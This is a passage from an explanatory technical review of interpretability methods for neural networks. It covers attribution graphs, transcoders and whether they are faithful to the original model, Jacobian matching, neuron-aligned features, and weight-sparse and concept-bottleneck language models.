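The researchers can now draw an attribution graph, which shows how the local replacement model gets from the prompt to the answer. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. An arrow from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two, including those through the frozen attention heads. Adding up the arrows that point to a feature gives its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active.

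In the acronym example, the graph has three main paths. "Digital" leads to features for producing a word that starts with D, "Analytics" to features for an A in second place, and "Group" to features for a G in third place. All three paths promote "DAG", partly through features for producing that whole word. Other features represent being inside an acronym whose N has already been written.

The replacement model's account of an answer leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their being inactive explains the answer. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for declining to answer. To explain why Haiku answers a question about someone, researchers need to know why these features are off. They found the features by comparing prompts about real and invented people, so they had to suspect what was missing before looking for it.

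Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. They estimate how much each node influences the answer along all paths, keep the most influential nodes that make up about 80% of the total influence, and remove weak arrows in a similar way. With these default settings, pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained.

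They show this trade-off for one graph of another acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources that the graph still contains and can explain:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers make it readable by grouping similar features by hand, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts. The published diagrams usually show only some of these groups, and the researchers didn't measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

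A graph also covers only one prompt. The fixed links between features should in principle apply to all prompts, but many of them seem to be interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined the links of 1,000 features in the 18-layer model, using about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the strongest positive links, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text. Such a link probably has no effect in practice, though the sample may have lacked text that activates both features.

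### Do interventions have the effects the graph predicts?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Digital" or "Analytics" features in this way weakened the features for saying a word that starts with "DA", as the graph predicted.

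In a more surprising test, Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. These results support the separation into two kinds of path more strongly than a precise account of how the model computes the last digit.

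These tests are easier to pass than they may seem. Suppose a graph contains a chain from feature A to B to C to the answer. In most of the tests, the researchers kept attention frozen in the original model too, so suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. Only the effects on C and the answer could realistically contradict the graph. They also usually tried each intervention over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.

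They therefore also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and measured how much each later feature changed. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked all the effects correctly. A feature's total influence in the graph also predicted its effect on the answer better than its activation or its direct arrow to the answer did. The graphs are therefore a reasonably good guide to which features matter.

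In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change to the residual stream at one token in both the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then measured how each later layer changed. One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 (0 means a perfect match).

The match got much worse over the following layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, while its size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation causes the error in size. In the original model, normalisation rescales the stream after a disturbance, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the value from before the disturbance.

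Larger transcoders matched the original model's answers more often than smaller ones did, but their responses to disturbances were slightly less accurate in direction and considerably less accurate in size. Choosing a transcoder by how often it gives the same token as the original could therefore favour one that predicts the effects of interventions less reliably.

The results are consistent with each other if the graphs identify important features and short-range effects better than they predict exact effects over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level. Coarse accuracy is enough to support a claim that "Digital" helps produce the D in "DAG", but not to predict how much the probability of "DAG" would fall if "Digital" were half as strong.

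### Replacing parts of an image generator

The same approach works, with changes, for image generators. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into an image in four steps. In its early layers, the model processes the caption and the image in two streams that exchange information only through attention. The researchers trained one transcoder per stream in each of the first 16 of these layers, or 32 in total. The model's other 41 layers have no transcoders, so the graphs don't cover them.

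The activations change as noise turns into an image, so each transcoder also receives the current step as an input. Without this input, the transcoders for the caption stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

Mazur and colleagues freeze attention and add corrections, much as the language-model researchers do, but each of their graphs explains the input to only one feature, at one place in the image and one step. For features in the image stream, earlier features accounted for 46% of that input in a typical pruned graph, errors for 30%, and the model's original inputs for 12%. The rest was lost to pruning and cut-offs. The graphs explained features in the caption stream much better, with other features accounting for 84% of their input.

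In graphs for 20 image features, the caption stream supplied about 90% of the influence at the first step and only 5% at the last. The researchers tested whether this pattern holds in the original model by suppressing the caption features for "cat". Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them in the last two never removed it. Earlier studies had already found that captions matter mostly at the start, so this result is mainly a useful check on the method.

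The graphs also helped correct mistakes. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. Its graph showed features on the words "stop sign" promoting red. The researchers compared several interventions on eight such prompts, with 30 images for each:

| Features suppressed | Right colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36% | 1% |
| "red" only | 56% | 0% |
| "red" and three that often activate with it | 77% | 22% |
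| "red" and three from the graph | 82% | 14% |

The graph was clearly more useful than the "red" feature alone. Its advantage over choosing features that activate together is less certain, because the difference in colour wasn't statistically significant and the difference in destroyed objects comes from one person's labels. When a vision-language model labelled the same images, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

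These interventions ran on the original model, with transcoders replacing only the layers that contained the altered features. They therefore test the graph's predictions without requiring every transcoder to be accurate. But the researchers multiplied the features by −80, far outside their normal range. The results are good evidence that the features can control colour, and weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute to it. The examples also came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they don't show how often a graph leads to a successful intervention.

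## Can a replacement model give the right output by a different mechanism?

Researchers don't know the steps by which a large language model reaches its answers, so they can't check directly whether a replacement model takes the same ones. They can check this in a network small enough that they can choose its computation themselves. In two experiments of this kind, transcoders matched a network's outputs closely, or even perfectly, while computing them in a different way.

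### A transcoder that memorises something the layer doesn't

In the first experiment, by Olah, a layer replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. It uses two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If $x_i$ is −0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer on lists of zeros and random numbers between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the same method as the layer, with one feature for each neuron.

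He then changed the training data. One list, $p$, had a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere, and it now made up 5% of the examples. The layer treats $p$ like any other list and takes the absolute value of each number separately. But the transcoder developed a feature that recognised $p$ as a whole and wrote out the answer:

$$p \;\text{ReLU}\bigl(\lambda\,(p \cdot x) - b\bigr)$$

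Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers that training adjusts. The sparsity penalty favours this memorised feature because it replaces the three active features that the layer's own method needs for $p$. Olah found that whether such features form depends on the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength.

The features that normally handle the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer activated on $p$. To see what can go wrong, suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, and that the feature for the first number computes ReLU($x_1 - x_2 - x_3$), with the same pattern for the other two. (These weights are invented for illustration.)

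| First three numbers | Layer's output | From the three ordinary features | From the memorised feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

This transcoder is right about single numbers and about $p$, but it gives all zeros for a list with two ones. If such lists are rare in the training data, the mistake hardly affects the average error.

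Language models probably memorise some passages, and a good transcoder should have features for them. But such a feature would look the same whether the model had memorised the passage or only the transcoder had, so researchers can't tell which happened by looking at the transcoder alone.

### Comparing how the two respond to small changes

The memorised feature gives the right answer for $p$ but responds wrongly to changes near it. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's output changes to (0.9, 1, 1). The transcoder in the example gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because its one active feature controls all three output numbers.

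The Jacobian describes such responses. It is a table of how much each output changes per unit of a very small change in each input:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

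The zeros in the first table show that the layer handles each number independently. Olah argues that for a single layer, the Jacobian comes close to describing the mechanism. The Jacobian is the sum of the products of each active neuron's output and input weights. It therefore reflects the weights without depending on arbitrary details, such as the order of the neurons.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

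$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two Jacobians. In the example it is 6, because six entries differ by 1. A layer whose input and output each have 4,096 numbers has a Jacobian with almost 17 million entries for every token, so computing it in full would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead picks a random direction $v$ and compares how the two outputs change when the input moves along it, $J_{\text{layer}}v$ and $J_{\text{transcoder}}v$. On average, this gives the same penalty with much less computation.

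In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. A transcoder could also correct the Jacobian with features that add little to a penalty on feature strengths. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(100$x$ − 99.99) has a strength of only 0.01 when $x$ is 1, but a slope of 100. Olah reduced this problem with a penalty that comes closer to counting active features.

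He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, which also help to represent other features. When that feature is active, the Jacobian has one large component for it and nine small ones for the other features. A transcoder that copied the small ones would be copying side effects of superposition. A moderate mismatch could therefore be harmless, but nobody has established how large a mismatch has to be before it causes problems.

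### A two-step calculation becomes a lookup table

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom than ordinary ones to depart from the original model, because their features can write to later layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this freedom on a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The result is true if a differs from b and c differs from d.

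The first layer has four neurons that check for differences, and the second has one neuron that combines the results:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Take a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. In the first layer, e = 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1, and h is also 1. The other two neurons get −3, which ReLU turns into 0. In the second layer, i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the expression is true. If d changes to −1, h becomes 0 and i = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the expression is false.

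The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It had 32 features available in each layer and reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of these each recognised one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true. The other four each recognised one way for a pair of input values to be equal.

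A feature for the input above could compute ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3). The sum before subtracting 3 is 4 for this input and at most 2 for the other 15, so the feature is active only for this input. It can then set e and h to 1 in the first layer's output and i to 1 in the second layer's. The transcoder therefore looks up the final answer from the inputs without using the intermediate results.

An explanation based on this transcoder would falsely predict that the second layer's answer doesn't depend on e, f, g and h. When the researchers cut the connection between the two layers, the original network could no longer compute the answer. They also trained a separate transcoder for each layer, and these reproduced the right steps. The second layer's transcoder read only the four intermediate results and was active only when the expression was true.

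The training objective favors the lookup table because the table needs no active features in the second layer, while a faithful account of a true input needs at least one in each layer. If the penalty counts only active features, a first-layer feature can write to the second layer without increasing the penalty.

The usual penalty for cross-layer transcoders also accounts for how strongly each feature writes, but it still favours the shortcut. It joins all the vectors a feature writes into one long vector and uses that vector's length. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If two features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 2. Over ten layers, the totals are about 3.2 for one feature and 10 for ten features.

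### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

A reader of an early version of this work objected that the researchers had compared the outputs only on inputs of 1 and −1, and suggested testing the network on other numbers. He thought an unfaithful replacement model matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

The lookup table described above would fail such a test. Let a = 1.5, b = −1.5, and c = d = 1. In the original network, e is 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so i is 2 − 1 = 1. The network outputs "true" even though c and d are equal, because the large difference between a and b is enough on its own. In the lookup table, the sum for each of the four "true" features is either 3 or −3. Subtracting 3 leaves none of them above zero, so the output is "false". Studying only the lookup table would therefore not reveal this flaw in the original network.

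One of the researchers replied that agreement on new inputs isn't enough to make a replacement model faithful, since two correct methods of multiplying always give the same answers. Which method the original uses still matters to someone who wants to change how it works. For example, cutting the connection between the layers changes the original XOR network's answers even on the 16 familiar inputs, and this can't be predicted from the cross-layer transcoder.

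### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps in language models?

If the sparsity penalty has the same effect in language models, early layers should have unusually many active features, because these can replace features in later layers. Lange and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders under similar conditions, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, so the pattern didn't simply reflect how GPT-2's activations differ between layers.

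They also traced answers from Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that included memorised passages, ordinary sentences and some they had written themselves. With the cross-layer transcoder, features in the first two layers accounted for nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted token, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. But different groups had trained the two sets of transcoders, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

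The pattern was less extreme in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base. It had 360 active features per token to divide among 36 layers, and training determined how many went to each. The number of active features peaked at about 14 in layer 16, near the middle of the model. A cross-layer transcoder with JumpReLU, the kind that Lange and colleagues used for GPT-2, peaked in the same layer.

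This partly makes sense because the middle layers are the hardest to imitate. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer ten active features, the reconstruction error was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. But in the flexible version, layer 3 received nearly 14 features despite its low error, and the last layer received less than one on average. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features being able to write to later layers, as Lange and colleagues had proposed.

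We can't tell from these counts whether a transcoder has skipped steps. The original model's layers may build up the same feature together, or a later layer may compute something new from an earlier layer's result. Lange and colleagues suggest testing this by cutting the later layer off from the earlier layer's result. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, and break if the later layer depends on that result.

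### Two explanations for one word in a licence

Two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same answer. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the widely used MIT software licence, and after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence.

Lange and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found two groups of features behind this prediction. One group promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Some direct links from words in the licence to the "sell" features may represent memorisation. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorised correction for the particular word.

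The cross-layer transcoder also had a feature for "sell", but the researchers couldn't find a counterpart to the present-tense features. The "sell" feature was linked mainly to features in the first two layers that either identified particular words or were almost always active. On this account, the model recognises the words of the licence and looks up what comes next.

The researchers have some evidence that the present-tense features are real. The features activated in the expected places in 11 of 20 prompts they generated with lists of present-tense verbs, and didn't activate in any of 20 prompts without such lists. Suppressing the features on the MIT licence changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On a made-up licence, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". A feature that only stored the MIT licence wouldn't have this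 effect on a new text.

This is good evidence that the model can use these directions to choose a verb's form, but weaker evidence that it normally does so for the MIT licence, because an intervention can also work through a pathway that is usually inactive. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the true mechanism. The model may use a lookup table here, in which case the per-layer transcoders would have added an intermediate step that doesn't matter. The researchers chose this example because the two explanations differed, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur. Another reader pointed out that this cross-layer transcoder may have missed one feature.

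The two explanations lead to different predictions. If general grammar contributes to the answer, changing the tense of the verbs before "and/or" should change the form of the next verb, even in a text the model has never seen. A lookup table for the MIT licence would not cover such a text.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In a real layer, researchers can't compare a transcoder with a known algorithm, but they can compare it with the layer's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign, because large positive and large negative values of a neuron in these models tend to occur on different inputs.

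They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single unit, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Two-thirds of the way through each model, neuron features accounted for between 38% and 83% of feature activations, although they were usually a much smaller share of the features. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, for example, they were 9% of the features and 64% of the activations. Neuron features were less common in the early layers of most models.

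Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer in Gemma 3 4B to see whether the two respond similarly to small changes in input. In the layer they studied most closely, the cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for only the features that copied neurons, and about 0.05 for all the other features. Almost all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer therefore came from the features that copied neurons.

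Some of the shortfall behind the 0.3 figure is expected, because a transcoder with a few dozen active features can't reproduce every detail of a layer with thousands of neurons. But keeping the same number of the most active neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is itself a sum of contributions from neurons. It also covers only very small changes, so switching off a whole feature could have effects that the Jacobian doesn't predict.

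Neuron features also recurred more reliably than other features when training started from different random weights. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both. With 256,000 features per transcoder, about 20,400 recurred, and about 12,600 of those were neuron features. Quadrupling each transcoder's size to a million features raised the number that recurred to only about 22,000, not much more than the 20,480 units in the layer.

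The transcoders above used TopK, and the result doesn't hold for every type. With JumpReLU, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, and only about 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what the other recurring features are.

There is direct evidence that neuron features matter for some tasks. Earlier research had found a small group of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. In three transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that matched these neurons. When they removed the features' contributions, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

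### Better reconstructions don't always give better predictions

If neuron features matter this much, researchers might be able to use the neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models that kept only the most active neurons for each token, about as many as a transcoder has active features. At first, these models reconstructed the layers' outputs badly and made poor predictions. After the researchers trained a linear map to adjust each layer's output, the models' predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than the transcoders' predictions did, although their reconstructions were still considerably worse.

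They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained the linear maps partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas the transcoders had been trained to reconstruct each layer. Some of the linear maps' advantage may come from that extra training.

A comparison of transcoders without such maps shows a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers started one transcoder's features at the reading directions of neurons and another's at random directions. The first had a slightly higher reconstruction error (0.209 compared with 0.195) but a lower KL divergence (1.16 compared with 1.29), and its Jacobian was slightly closer to the layer's. Researchers who compare transcoders by reconstruction error alone can therefore choose the one that matches the model's predictions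 less closely.

### Concepts that single neurons miss

Transcoders were still clearly better than neurons at finding very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they picked the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers that best detected it. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that activated them most strongly contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

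A classifier that combined eight neurons from one layer could detect the pairs almost perfectly, so the neurons did contain the information. The model spreads it over several neurons, and the transcoder had gathered it into one readable feature.

How well this works depends on how the transcoder is trained. A transcoder for Qwen 3 4B that learned nested dictionaries of different sizes found the right pair in 21.7% of cases, while an ordinary TopK transcoder found it in 2.6%. On 113 broader properties, such as a text's language or sentiment, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best transcoder feature in every model tested.

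A feature can also be useful without matching any one neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active. One also responds to words about transparency, another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "Ted". One of the researchers' own transcoders had two features that responded only to "red", each close to a combination of a few of these neurons. The first two neurons together influence the model's prediction, so a feature that combines them may describe the computation better than either one alone.

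But a readable combination isn't necessarily a step in the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure how far the original model represents the word pairs and the separate "red" features.

They also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron in the layer it read from. One would expect this if such features often replace several steps with one, but a feature that several layers actually build together might look the same.

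### Changing how researchers train transcoders

Lange and colleagues proposed several ways to discourage cross-layer transcoders from skipping steps, but had not tested them systematically. The most direct is to calculate each feature's penalty by adding up the lengths of the vectors it writes to each layer, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. A feature that writes equally to ten layers would then receive the same penalty as ten separate features. One researcher who tried this informally on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The penalty may not be the main cause of the uneven distribution in those models, or training may have produced another way around it.

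Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, for example the next five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. In a model with 80 layers, a full cross-layer transcoder needs weights for 3,240 pairs of layers, and the restricted version needs about 400. But the restricted version could still skip steps within its range, and it would need a chain of separate features to represent one that persists through many layers.

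A more radical option is to replace the features themselves. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues suspect that transcoders' lookup features for addition miss a more general method in the original model. They also suspect that a transcoder would need an astronomical number of features to cover everything a large model does. Like features, the parts of their alternative switch on only for certain inputs, but each active part multiplies the layer's input by a matrix instead of writing along one fixed direction. A single part can therefore give many different outputs, depending on the input.

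In an 18-layer model, this design matched the original layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. The transcoders' match seemed to get worse as they grew, while the new design's stayed more stable. Part of this advantage is built into the design, because each matrix can contribute many reading and writing directions to the Jacobian, while each active transcoder feature can contribute only one of each. The results are preliminary, and the better match makes the explanation harder to read. Researchers can usually say when a part is active, such as on Spanish text, but have more trouble saying what its matrix does. Some parts that carried information between features were active on common words such as "is" and had no clear role.

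## How much capability or computation does a readable model cost?

A transcoder can reach the right output through different steps than the layer it imitates. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model that people can read directly, without a surrogate. Whether this is practical depends on how much worse that model performs and how much more computation it takes to train and run.

### Many good models, perhaps one readable one

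Rudin argues for building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, and denies that this has to reduce accuracy. She reasons that many different models often fit the same data about equally well (the Rashomon effect), and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. In one of her examples, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again within two years about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that can draw on more than 130 factors.

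Ties like this are common in small tables of data. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether a complicated model is really a point or two better than a simple one. The inputs are also few and already meaningful, such as a person's age. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, the popularity of black-box models is weak evidence that they are needed.

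The argument is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. It is also weaker for text generation. A language model has to store many facts to predict text well, such as the capitals of all the American states, and a model made of three rules can't contain them. Researchers also have so much training and test data that they can detect very small differences in prediction error, which means fewer models count as equally accurate.

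But a readable model can be long if people can consult it one part at a time. For language models, the more useful question is whether a model can both predict text well and consist of parts a person can follow.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build readable models. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. In their models, almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

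The researchers trained the models to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. For example, if only two weights can stay in the row (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7), it becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. They usually started with a dense model and removed more weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

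The one part of the model left dense was a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. People can read this table directly, and it stores common pairs of tokens so that the sparse weights don't have to.

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable contains a set or a string. For each task, they searched automatically for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The search could switch off individual neurons, entries in an attention head's queries, keys and values, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. It did this by replacing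 each one with its average activation over the training data.

On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many non-zero weights connecting their parts as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the researchers counted. Their search removed neurons and other parts, but not individual connections. Suppose ten neurons remain and each can read from ten entries of the residual stream. The circuit in a dense model then has 100 connections, even if only 20 matter. The circuit in a sparse model with three non-zero weights per neuron has at most 30. A search that also removed unimportant connections might find smaller circuits in the dense model.

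### What the circuits look like

One of the circuits uses only nine connections to close strings. A neuron near the start of the model activates on both single and double opening quotation marks. Another neuron's activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model produces.

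A circuit for nested lists led to a less obvious prediction. Python lists begin with a square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Another head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. The invented numbers below show why this can go wrong if the threshold is 0.15:

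| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short and flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat |
| short and nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested |
| long and nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | flat |

Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete sparse model, and it did fail on long nested lists. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These are strong tests because the researchers predicted the mistakes from the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This fits the idea that they count brackets the same way, but other counting methods could also fail on long lists.

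The researchers chose the three circuits they examined closely because they looked simple, and each still took about a day of work. They simplified the bracket circuit further by hand, removing parts they judged redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. The circuit for remembering a variable's type was harder to separate into clear steps.

The individual parts of a circuit can also have other uses. The main parts of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits, and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. Its claim that a large fraction of all parameters have an explanation is less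 impressive, because that fraction includes the zeros, which it counts as trivially explained.

### A hundred to a thousand times the computation

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model took one day to train, a sparse one would take between about three months and nearly three years on the same hardware.

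Better methods could reduce the extra computation, since many neurons in the current models do nothing. But part of the problem is the hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for such blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will be able to train a readable frontier model this way.

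With a fixed number of parameters, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. More training data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

A model can lose much less capability if only some of its computation is made sparse. Barez and colleagues describe how Draye and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing language model so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens. The model performed almost as well as before, and attribution graphs built from it were easier to analyse. But sparse attention doesn't make the MLP layers any more readable.

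Constraining one part of a model can also move the mixing of features elsewhere. In SoLU, an earlier design, the most active neurons in each layer suppressed the others. More neurons then responded to only one concept each, but the weakly active ones still carried mixtures of features. The normalisation that followed could amplify these mixtures, so later layers could still use them.

### Connecting a readable model to an existing one

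Even a perfectly readable model doesn't explain another model that people already use, because the two may work differently. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model to follow the computation of an existing dense one.

"Bridges" connect the dense model to the sparse one, with one bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises errors in this translation. It also runs combinations of the two models, in which one processes the text up to a certain layer and the other takes over. Any difference between a combination's predictions and the dense model's is penalised too. The sparse model therefore has to match the dense model's final output and also produce activations that the dense model can use at every layer.

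In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the value that recorded the type of mark and calculated how it would change for a single mark. They then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", which requires a colon at the end. The colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

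These results show that a readable part of the sparse model can help researchers control the dense one. They are weaker evidence that the two models work the same way, because an intervention can act through a pathway that the dense model doesn't normally use. The researchers chose the values by hand, reported only two examples, and used models with only four layers. The bridged sparse model is still a surrogate, so researchers have to check its faithfulness as they would for a transcoder.

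Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important subjects, such as deception or refusal. This would require less computation than imitating everything a large model does. It could also make the sparse model less reliable on inputs outside those subjects, as happened with compressed copies.

### Language models built around named concepts

Other researchers leave most of the model dense but make it predict through named concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) did this for classification and text generation in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. In classification, their models were competitive with ordinary ones and sometimes better. This fits Rudin's argument, because choosing among a few labels may require only a few concepts. Sun and colleagues describe generation as the harder task, and for it they emphasise that named neurons helped them detect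 concepts and control the text.

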